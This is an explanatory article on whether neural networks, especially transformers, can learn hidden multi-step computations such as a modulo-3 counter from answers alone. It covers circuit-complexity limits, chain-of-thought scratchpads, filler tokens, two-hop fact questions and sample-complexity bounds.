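# Learning hidden multi-step computation from inputs and outputs alone

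## What the learner is shown and what stays hidden

Many processes reach their result through steps that nobody records. A log may record the request a program received and the number it printed, but not the loops it ran in between. Learning a hidden multi-step computation means fitting a model, now usually a neural network, to such records so that it gives the right output for new inputs. The subject draws on learning theory, the theory of computation and experiments with language models. Researchers ask whether a learner given only inputs and final outputs can learn to carry out the missing steps, or some other computation with the same results, and how anyone could tell when that computation has finished.

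### A counter with three states

A counter modulo 3 is about the smallest machine that raises these problems. It holds one of three values, 0, 1 or 2, and starts at 0. At each step it reads a number, adds it to the value it holds and keeps the remainder after division by 3. Suppose it reads 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
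| State after the step | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State in answers-only data | | | | | | | | 1 |

The working is the sequence of states between the input and the final output. Answers-only data omit it, so in this example the learner sees only the eight input symbols and the final output, 1. Each of the seven hidden states could have any of three values, so the final output alone is compatible with 3⁷ = 2,187 different sequences of hidden states.

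The counter is a step-by-step automaton, which papers call a semiautomaton. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, define it as a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols and a fixed rule δ for moving between states:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after step t, and σ_t is the symbol the machine reads at that step. For the counter, δ(q, σ) is the remainder of q + σ after division by 3, so a nine-entry table (three states by three symbols) holds the whole rule. The number of steps, T, is 8. With two states and the inputs 0 and 1, the same machine computes parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even).

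The counter is a toy problem, but it belongs to a class that large systems still handle poorly. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates updates like x = 4, which overwrite a value, from updates like x = x + 5, which build on the old one. Commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on overwriting, but their accuracy on updates that build on the old value fell steeply as the sequences grew.

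### Networks, layers and gradient descent

A sequence learner takes in a string of symbols, called tokens, and returns a prediction. A recurrent network is a sequence learner that reads the tokens one at a time and updates an internal list of numbers by the same rule at every step. The classic version is the LSTM (long short-term memory). Recurrent networks have the same step-by-step structure as the counter. Liu and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can imitate any step-by-step automaton as long as its update rule can express δ.

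The transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all its input tokens in parallel. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from other positions (in language models, only earlier ones), and a small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. One such run is called a single pass. To write a longer text, the system adds the chosen token to the input and runs again.

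A transformer's single pass uses the same number of layers however long the input is, and often fewer layers than the hidden process has steps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers owe much of their success to being able to re-examine the whole input, so they often retrieve information from the text instead of tracking a state. They can also work around the fixed number of layers by writing out steps, which feeds results from the deep layers back into the first layer as new tokens.

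Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that govern all this processing, which start out random. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the right answer, and gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats, often many thousands of times. When the training data for the counter contains only answers, the loss compares the network's prediction with a single symbol, the final 1, so anything the network learns about the eight steps must come from that comparison.

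### Four kinds of training

| Training | What the examples hold | How the trained network answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | the input and the final 1 | in a single pass |
| Training on the working | the input and the states 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | it writes the states, then the answer |
| Working later withdrawn | the states at first, later only the final 1 | in a single pass |
| Reward for the final answer | the input and a check on the final 1 | it writes steps of its own, then the answer |

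Many papers call direct training end-to-end training. Working written out in words or symbols is called a chain of thought. The goal of training that removes the working is internalisation, where the network learns to give the same answer without writing out its steps.

Training on answers alone and answering in a single pass are separate conditions, and a network can meet one without the other. A network rewarded for correct final answers may have seen no worked examples of the task, yet it can write any number of lines before answering. If a network is instead trained with worked steps that are later removed, it answers in one pass but has already seen the steps. A claim that a network "learned from answers alone" can therefore mean either that its training data contained no worked steps or that it answers without writing any.

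### From program text to scratchpads

In *Learning to Execute*, an early test of direct training, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) generated short Python programs with arithmetic, if-statements and simple loops. They trained an LSTM with about 2.5 million parameters to read each program character by character and then output the number it would print. One program starts from 8584, adds 920 eight times and then adds two more constants. The network received the program's text and the answer, 25011, but none of the running totals. Training was difficult until they used a curriculum, which orders examples by difficulty. Even then, steadily increasing the difficulty sometimes worked worse than using no curriculum. Mixing in hard programs from the start worked much better, and a network trained this way added nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

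That figure is generous because Zaremba and Sutskever supplied the correct earlier digits of the answer when scoring each digit. They note that accuracy would almost surely be lower without this help. For a program that adds 4729 to 1079 ten times, the right answer is 48369, and the network trained with the best curriculum gave 48009, which is wrong only in the third and fourth digits. This looks more like an estimate than the result of ten additions, though one example proves little. Zaremba and Sutskever wrote that they did not know how far the learned algorithm was from the correct one.

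Seven years later, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) left the network as it was and changed the examples. To teach a transformer 29 + 57, they had it write that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally the sum, 86. They called the space for these lines a scratchpad. Their models trained on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could do such sums, and their accuracy on nine- and ten-digit sums kept improving with model size. Models trained only on the bare sums failed even at the largest size tested, a billion parameters.

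Writing out intermediate steps also helped with programs, though a model may need many worked examples to benefit. On small synthetic Python programs, a scratchpad model, which wrote out each executed line and the values of the variables, got 41.5% right, while a directly trained model got 20%. On programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the direct model did better, getting 10.3% of test tasks right against 5.1%. After Nye and colleagues added about 17,000 machine-written programs to the training data, the scratchpad model rose to 17.3% and the direct model fell to 5.1%.

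A scratchpad should help because each pass through the model computes only a small step, the result is written into the text for later passes to use, and the number of passes can grow with the problem. Nye and colleagues tested whether the steps helped only by providing richer training data. They took a model trained with the scratchpad on addition, retrained it to give sums directly, and found no significant benefit over direct training from the start. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from writing out the steps when answering.

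The method changed practice because it worked with ordinary language models and needed no new architecture. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* recounts how a Google team showed in 2022 that just asking a language model for a step-by-step solution could let it solve problems that had been out of reach. It also describes how quickly the habit spread. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the scratchpad as a prompting technique and mentions that it originated in supervised training.

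However, someone still had to supply the steps. Nye and colleagues thought designing them by hand for every new task was unsatisfactory. They proposed trying reinforcement learning next, rewarding the model for correct answers, and more so when it used fewer scratchpad tokens.

### What the missing steps cost on the counter

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained networks on this kind of counter and searched for the smallest training set that sufficed. With modulus 3 and inputs of five symbols, a six-layer transformer needed 119 of the 243 possible inputs when it saw only answers, but just 16 when it wrote the running states after the input. With mixed lengths from two to ten symbols, it did not learn from answers alone even with the largest training set, while 465 examples with written states sufficed. An LSTM learned the mixed-length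 task from 122 examples with answers alone, so the difficulty lies partly in the transformer.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried a format that gives the network the state at each input symbol as a target but doesn't let it read back its own earlier states. With this format, the transformer needed 91 examples on the five-symbol inputs, much closer to 119 than to 16.

Many experiments on state tracking use that format. The main experiments of Liu and colleagues supply the correct state at every one of 100 positions, so their successes do not count as learning from answers alone. When they hid more of the states, transformers could fail to find good solutions, while an LSTM continued to perform well. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues found a similar result with a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on Python sessions that shuffle variables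 and occasionally print part of the result. The model rapidly lost track of the variables as the printouts went from every command to every fourth.

### The function and the procedure

A learner that always outputs the right remainder has learned the counter's function, but it may not have learned the counter's procedure, which passes through the states 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. It could add up all eight inputs to get 10 and take the remainder once. It could read from right to left, passing through the states 1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, 1. Or it could add neighbours in pairs to get 0, 2, 2, 0, then pair those to get 2 and 2, and reach 1 in three rounds instead of eight steps. These methods give the same answer on every possible input, so no amount of answers-only data can favour one over another.

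Liu and colleagues use the word "shortcut" for a network that reproduces the automaton with far fewer layers than steps, as the pairing method would allow. A perfect shortcut gives the same correct answers faster, but an imperfect one can fail on inputs unlike those in training. Suppose a network adds up the inputs and has memorised the remainder for each total it saw in training. If it was trained on inputs of eight symbols, which never total more than 16, it hasn't learned the remainder for 40, a total that inputs of twenty symbols can reach. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern with parity, where their transformers failed on sequences whose number of ones was rare in training. The procedure a network learns can therefore matter even to someone who only wants correct answers.

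### What "can it learn?" runs together

Part of the question is whether any setting of the network's parameters carries out the computation. Mathematicians can often settle this with a proof, without training the network. But as Quanta Magazine cautions, proving that a transformer can solve a problem in principle does not imply that training will lead it to the solution.

Whether the data determine the rule depends on which examples the learner sees. Suppose someone already knows that the hidden machine has three states, starts at 0, reads from left to right and outputs its last state. Nine well-chosen examples then determine the whole rule. Three inputs of one symbol fill in the table's row for state 0, and six inputs of two symbols, starting with 1 or 2, fill in the rest. A poor choice of examples can leave the rule undetermined, however many there are. If every training input had nine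 symbols, a counter that added an extra 1 at each step would give the same answers as the true one, because nine extra ones leave no remainder when divided by 3. On an input of eight symbols, the two counters would give different answers. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem formally and distinguishes the number of examples a learner needs from the computing time it takes to find a rule that fits them.

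Finding the rule is a separate difficulty. With three states and three symbols, there are only 3⁹ = 19,683 possible rules, and a computer could check them all in moments. Gradient descent instead adjusts parameters a little at a time and may never reach the right rule. Liu and colleagues report unstable training and give the best result from 20 runs. Ebrahimi and colleagues count a training set as sufficient if one run in 15 succeeds. In such papers, "can learn" means only that some run did well.

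A network that does well on its training examples may still fail on new inputs of the same length, or succeed on those and fail on longer ones. Answering correctly on inputs longer than those in training is called length generalisation. It is stronger evidence that the network has learned a reusable step than high accuracy at familiar lengths is.

Finally, the learner may have to tell when the computation is done. This is easy for the counter, which stops when the input runs out. It is harder for a process that halves a number until the result is odd, because 40 takes three steps and 48 takes four, even though the two inputs have the same length. Joshi and colleagues fix the number of steps in advance and note that padding could bring shorter chains to that length, which works whenever a maximum is known beforehand.

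## How many steps fit into a single pass

Each of the counter's eight updates depends on the state before it. A transformer that answers in a single pass has to fit this chain of updates, or some substitute for it, into its layers. At each position, a layer can use the output of the layer below at that position and earlier ones, but nothing from higher layers. With L layers, a result therefore goes through at most L rounds of processing before the model must answer. A longer input adds more positions to process in parallel in each round, but it doesn't add rounds.

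A transformer can carry out many more updates than it has layers, because many computations don't have to go one step at a time. If every layer carried out exactly one update, a four-layer transformer could not update the counter at the fifth symbol.

### Combining updates in pairs

The counter gives the same result however one groups the additions, which is why the pairing method from the previous section works:

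| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| After level 1 | 0, 2, 2, 0 |
| After level 2 | 2, 2 |
| After level 3 | 1 |

The additions within a level don't depend on each other, so they can all happen at once. Each level halves the number of values, so T updates take about log₂ T levels, which is three for eight updates, ten for a thousand and twenty for a million.

Other automata have no numbers to add, and the same symbol may do different things in different states. Pairing still works if each symbol stands for a table that lists, for every state, the state that follows. Looking up each result of one table in the next combines the two into a single table. In the counter, the symbol 1 is the table 0→1, 1→2, 2→0, and the symbol 2 is the table 0→2, 1→0, 2→1. Combined, they leave every state unchanged, which is why the first pair in the example gives 0. After the last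 level, a single table covers the whole input, and the answer is its entry for the starting state.

On this basis, Liu and colleagues prove that every step-by-step automaton has a transformer solution whose number of layers grows only as log T. For many automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow. With the counter, attention can average all the inputs at once. Multiplying the average by the length gives the total, 10 in the example, and the small network that follows can take the remainder. Liu and colleagues extend this idea to every automaton that breaks down into counters and simple memories, so that the number of layers depends on the automaton and not on T.

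Pairing suits small machines because each table needs an entry for every state. A table for three states is trivial, but a program with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, which is too many to tabulate. Pairing is therefore little use for a process that carries a lot of information from step to step.

### What circuit theory rules out

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to show what no fixed stack of layers can do. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal crosses on its way to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows, whose number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n, and whose gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs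 are 1, so it lets the circuit count in one level.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published in 2023. The theorem shows that a TC⁰ circuit family can compute a single pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers, assuming that the context length is polynomial in n and that the network's numbers have on the order of log n bits. For an input of a million tokens, that is about 20 bits or a small multiple of that, which is enough to hold a count or a position but not the whole input. If the numbers stay a fixed size as the input grows, the transformer drops to a weaker class, AC⁰, whose circuits lack majority gates and can't compute parity.

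A single pass therefore can't solve a problem outside TC⁰ on long inputs, regardless of training. It is hard to prove that a problem lies outside TC⁰. The next class up, NC¹, allows only gates with at most two inputs, but it lets the depth grow as log n. The pairing tree has that form, so every step-by-step automaton belongs to NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't, but nobody has proved it.

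The usual test case is tracking rearrangements of five objects, such as cups on a table. The input is a long list of instructions for moving the cups, and the answer is their final arrangement. David Barrington showed in 1989 that this problem is as hard as anything in NC¹. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve it in a single pass at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, so the claim that no transformer can do this rests on the conjecture that the two classes differ.

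Some problems seem to require more than logarithmic depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning in a Markov decision process, where a planner chooses a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. An ordinary computer can solve this problem in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures no circuit of logarithmic depth can solve it, so there would be no equivalent of the pairing trick.

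These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out a transformer doing eight updates, or a hundred, in one pass. For any fixed input length, a large enough network could in principle store every answer. Researchers have to measure how many steps a particular network can do.

### The steps that small transformers track

He and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-object problem, restricted to the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, a set called A₅. The networks received the correct running result at every position, which makes the task easier to learn in a single pass than it would be from answers alone.

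Each network followed the sequence correctly for a limited number of steps and made errors after that. The limit was about 8 steps with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. For a given number of layers, it stayed about the same regardless of input length.

All three networks tracked far more steps than they had layers, so they must have combined several updates per layer. They still fell short of perfect pairing, and the number of steps grew a little less than fourfold with each doubling of the layers. If each level of the tree took a fixed number of layers, each doubling would roughly square the number of steps, from 8 to 64 to about 4,000.

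Networks may also fail to learn a shortcut that exists in theory. On another group of 60 elements, for which a fixed-depth solution exists, the networks got only a quarter of the answers right at length 128.

### The depth of current language models

Counting layers is a crude way to compare real models, since one layer contains many operations in a row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a finer count called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest run of dependent operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two levels, using the same pairing as in the counter. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 9.

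For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the calculated upper bounds are 4,490 steps for the smallest model analysed and 11,662 for the largest. Input length has little effect. For the largest model, the formula is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so a full context of about 131,000 tokens adds only 340 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used an automatic calculator and reports an upper bound of 21,235 at 256,000 tokens for a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B.

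These figures count operations such as multiplication and addition, and a single update of a hidden process may take many of them, so 11,662 should not be read as a number of reasoning steps. The count is more useful for following change over time. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a closely related measure tracks the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computational depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, extra depth can't account for much of what has changed since GPT-4. Designs that feed internal states back through the network could raise the figure sharply, and a later section covers those that repeat a block of layers.

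### What written steps add

A model can get around the limit by writing out its steps, since writing T tokens takes T passes in a row, each building on the last. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, showed that if the number of written tokens can grow polynomially with the input length, a transformer can solve problems that no single pass can, given the usual conjectures in complexity theory.

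He and colleagues trained transformers on the five-object problem to write the running arrangement after every instruction, and accuracy was 100% at every length up to 128. When they then replaced the written arrangements with meaningless symbols before the network answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing among the 60 arrangements would give (1.7%).

He and colleagues also tried shorter chains, in which the network wrote only every second arrangement, every fourth, and so on. None of these networks beat guessing. They take this as support for their theory, but the depth limit can't explain the mildest cases. Writing every second arrangement requires only two rearrangements per pass, and networks of the same kind had tracked about 30 without writing anything. The failure more likely lies in the training.

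A proof that written steps suffice in principle may still rely on an impractical number of them. Earlier proofs had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape of memory one cell at a time. Crossing the tape takes many moves, so a program that needs t steps on an ordinary computer could need on the order of t² written tokens.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) remove most of that waste in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*. Whenever the program changes a memory cell, their transformer logs the cell's address and new value. To read a cell, it uses attention to find the most recent entry with that address, however far back it is. Each program step takes about w² tokens, where w is the number of bits in an address. For a program of 10,000 steps on an input of 1,000 items, w is about 14. Ignoring constant factors,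 the log takes about 2 million tokens, compared with 100 million for the Turing machine route.

In this version, the network can get slightly wider as the problem grows. Li, Svete and colleagues also give two fixed-width versions, one that passes along lists of numbers instead of written tokens and one that adds a simple recurrent layer. All three constructions show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them.

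### Filler and pause tokens

Suppose a model has to put a hundred dots after the question before it answers. The dots are the same for every question, so they carry no information and can't feed results from the final layer back into the network. But they give the network a hundred more positions. At each one, the layers can use attention to compute something from the question, and the answer position can then use the results.

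Filler tokens of this kind supply width. For example, a list of 20 numbers contains 1,140 groups of three, and a network asked whether any three of them add up to zero could check different groups at different dots, all at once, because the checks don't depend on each other. But every path from question to answer still crosses at most L layers. He and colleagues make the same point in terms of circuits, noting that filler keeps the computation inside TC⁰ and can only help with work that runs in parallel. When they replaced the five-object network's written arrangements with filler, the network could only guess, even though it had plenty of extra positions.

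Early language models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly, even where it might have helped (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024). *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, which reports this, tested whether transformers were unable to use filler or just hadn't learned to, and found that small transformers could learn. As *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises the result, they learned only when their training included written working made for the task, with steps that could run in parallel.

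Pause tokens are a variant whose meaning the network learns. Sachin Goyal and colleagues added a special token to the vocabulary and gave the network several copies of it before it answered. Brauer and colleagues report that this improved results on a range of benchmarks when the token was present from pretraining onwards, but gave mixed results when it was added only in fine-tuning.

Newer and larger models do benefit from filler without any such training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported in December 2025 that recent models did better at maths without writing out their working if the prompt contained filler or repeated the problem. In a 2026 follow-up, he tested models on questions that chain several facts together. Brauer and colleagues cite one of his results, in which 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions from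 18% to 34%.

Brauer and colleagues themselves tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states anyone can inspect. The models had to answer at once, with or without filler between question and answer:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | 54% → 72% | |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
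| Solve a small chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question had no effect. That makes sense, because in a language model the filler positions can't attend to later text.

To see what happens at the dots, Brauer and colleagues converted the internal state at each position and layer into the token it most resembled. On the two-fact sums, the first fact tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones, while the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got a sum wrong, both facts were usually there but the sum wasn't. The researchers also copied the stored states at the dots from one question into another. On the one-fact task, this switched 13% of the answers outright to the other question's answer, so the dots were evidently carrying part of the calculation.

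The equations, in which each value depends on the one before, offer some evidence on depth. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, with earlier ones in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 filler dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared right before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task, but the pattern is what one would expect if filler gives the model more positions to compute in but no additional sequential steps.

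Filler can improve a model's answers without extra work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, blocked the filler positions in one open model, Qwen3-235B, from attending to any earlier text. Filler still helped on multiplication without example problems. The blocked positions couldn't have been working on the question, so they may have helped by shifting attention or by changing the position of the answer. Neither imitation of examples nor reinforcement learning gave the same model an advantage from filler that lasted into testing.

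### Language models that must answer at once

Many questions don't require written working. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* compared direct answers with chains of thought on 20 datasets and 14 models, and found that chains of thought gave large benefits mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, both methods had almost the same accuracy unless the question or response contained an equals sign. Tests of single-pass computation therefore focus on arithmetic and questions that require combining facts.

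Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models two kinds of problem. The nested arithmetic problems, modelled on Greenblatt's, contained five to seven operations, and the others asked for the product of two four-digit numbers. Each prompt showed ten solved examples with answers and no working. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning mode and asked for the answer immediately, sometimes after filler that counted from 1 to 100. A selection of the results:

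| Model | Nested arithmetic, direct | With filler | Multiplication, direct | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
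| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The asterisks mark models for which outsiders can't write the beginning of the reply, which may distort the comparison. The most striking gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, comes from this group, and the "up to 13 percentage points" in the paper's abstract evidently excludes it. GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores also need careful interpretation. Baherwani and colleagues had no control over how each provider ran its model, and they present the table as evidence about filler, not as a ranking.

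Almost every model did better at multiplication than at nested arithmetic, sometimes by a wide margin. Circuit theory suggests one reason. Multiplying two numbers is a TC⁰ problem, because the digit products don't depend on each other and a shallow circuit can add them up. In nested arithmetic, an outer operation needs the result of the inner one. A high score on long multiplication shows that a single pass can do a lot of computation, but it is weaker evidence of how many steps the pass can do in sequence.

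Filler also helped unevenly, and its effect on one kind of problem didn't carry over to another, even for the same model. It didn't help Kimi K2.5 on nested arithmetic, but Brauer and colleagues saw the model rise from 31% to 46% on their equations.

Models normally rely heavily on their written steps for harder maths. A study by He and colleagues had four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, work through MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The researchers then replaced the working with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%, with the largest model scoring highest. On AIME 2024, a harder school competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

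Such a drop doesn't show that the model had too few layers. In a simpler test, He and colleagues described the five-object problem to Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With only four rotations, Qwen3-32B got 62% right when it wrote out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, no model in the family got more than 3%. They did equally badly on a version that amounts to adding numbers modulo 60, which a shallow network can solve at any length. Four steps should fit easily into a model the size of Qwen3-32B, so something other than depth was limiting it.

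### Worked solutions in the training text

None of these language models learned from answers alone. Their pretraining text includes textbooks, forum posts and homework solutions that spell out intermediate steps, and most recent models were trained further on long chains of thought. A model that solves a nested sum in one pass may have learned to do so from thousands of worked examples. Its score is evidence of how many steps fit into a single pass, but doesn't show whether the same network would have learned the skill from questions and answers alone.

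The training text can also contain the answer itself. This is a minor problem for arithmetic, because no corpus is likely to list the products of all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, but it is much more serious for facts.

### Questions that need two facts

A two-hop question asks for a fact about something that the question doesn't name. To say which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model has to find the year and then the host. With only two dependent steps, this is about the smallest test of hidden sequential work. But Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, point out that a model might answer correctly without finding the year, either because it saw "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same text or because it guessed a common country.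 They therefore excluded questions in which the name in the question and the answer could have appeared together in training.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up, but they could succeed when one was made up and the other came from ordinary pretraining. The successes count as real two-step computation, since no text could have contained the combined answer.

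A model sees invented facts only during a short fine-tuning and may store them differently from facts it has read in hundreds of contexts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by putting all the necessary facts in the prompt. The prompt states people's birth years, and the model must follow a link from one person to another and then give that person's birth year. Most models the researchers pretrained stayed near the guessing rate of 33.3%. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

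Greenblatt's three-fact results for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that much larger models have moved beyond this, at least on well-known facts. Still, the dozens of layers in these networks could accommodate far more than two steps, and the failures probably stem from where a network stores its facts. A 2024 study by Eden Biran and colleagues, summarised by Brauer and colleagues, found that models tend to work out the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. When the researchers fed a state from a late layer back into an earlier one, up to 66% of the previously wrong answers came out right. The model had the connecting fact, but it seems to have retrieved it only after the layers that could have looked up the next one.

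That would also fit the results of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). Its models combined facts reliably when the second hop resembled those in training and failed when it didn't, even though they could recall each fact by itself. A network that stores a fact for direct questions may have no copy of it in the higher layers, where a second hop would need it.

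## Whether inputs and outputs determine the procedure

A network with more than enough layers for a computation can still learn the wrong one, because several rules can fit the same training examples. The number of examples needed to exclude the wrong rules depends on the data and on the learner's prior assumptions. Most of the theory on this question covers an idealized learner with unlimited computing power.

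### One rule applied T times

Joshi and colleagues model the hidden process as a single rule, f, that reads a string of symbols and produces one more symbol. The process appends this symbol to the string and applies f again. After T rounds, the last symbol is the answer and the T − 1 symbols before it are the intermediate steps. A language model that writes out its reasoning works this way, with f standing for one pass through the network. The counter also works this way, with f finding the last state it wrote and the next unread input, then looking up the new state in its table.

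The learner knows T and a class F of candidate rules, one of which is the true rule. Training inputs come at random from a fixed source. Each example shows an input with either the whole chain or only the chain's last symbol. Examples of the second kind are answers-only data. In both cases, the learner has to predict the last symbol for a new input from the same source. Its error is the probability of a wrong prediction. Because an unlucky training sample can mislead any learner, the theory allows a small probability δ that the error exceeds a limit ε.

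The number of examples a learner needs depends on whether every step uses the same rule. In a version that Eran Malach studied in 2023, each step may use a different rule from the class, so the learner must find T rules. In the worst case, the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to T, even if the learner sees the whole chain.

### Excluding wrong rules by counting

Suppose F is finite and the learner picks any rule that gives the right answer on all m training examples. Consider a bad rule, one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A single random example fails to expose it with probability less than 1 − ε, so m independent examples all fail to expose it with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |F| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is less than |F| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for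 m gives (1/ε)(ln|F| + ln(1/δ)). Joshi and colleagues use a textbook version that is twice as large:

m = (2/ε)(ln|F| + ln(1/δ))

The formula doesn't include T or anything about the intermediate steps. Each rule determines the answer to every input, so running the rules for longer can't produce more candidates than there are rules. For the counter, which has 19,683 possible tables, about 2,900 random examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence, whether the inputs have eight symbols or eight million. The first section showed that nine well-chosen examples would be enough, but the bound has to hold for every source of inputs.

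Joshi and colleagues apply the same count to Turing machines. Their machines read 0, 1 or a blank from the current cell of the tape, and the answer is the symbol the machine writes at step T. For each combination of state and symbol, the machine's table gives the next state, the symbol to write (0 or 1) and the move (left, right or none). A machine with 10 states has 30 entries in its table, with 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 possibilities for each, so there are at most 60³⁰ tables, or about 2 × 10⁵³. The natural logarithm of that number is 122.8. For 1% error with 99% confidence, the bound is therefore 200 × (122.8 + 4.6), or about 25,500 examples, regardless of the number of steps.

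Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds fewer than 2,000 examples, whereas reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number by ten. A machine with 100 states needs about 385,000 examples. The number of states corresponds to program length here, and Joshi and colleagues stress that a short program can have a very long runtime.

All of this assumes a learner that can find a table matching all 25,500 answers. Trying 10⁵³ tables one by one is infeasible, and the next section discusses how much computation it takes to find a consistent rule by other means. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the training source, so the first section's counter with the extra 1 would count as a perfect solution if every input had nine symbols. Joshi and colleagues leave length generalisation to future work.

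### Classes too large to count

When rules contain real numbers, their class is infinite and ln|F| is useless, so learning theorists measure how flexible the class is instead. For rules that output yes or no, the usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, the class of rules "yes if the number is at least c", with one rule for every c, has VC dimension 1. For any single number, some of these rules output yes and others output no, but no rule outputs yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. In ordinary one-step learning, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

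The Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, describes a harder game, in which a questioner chooses each input after learning the answer to the previous one. The dimension is the largest number of questions the questioner can ask such that every possible sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. For the rules about c, this number is infinite, because the questioner can always ask about a number between the largest input answered no and the smallest input answered yes.

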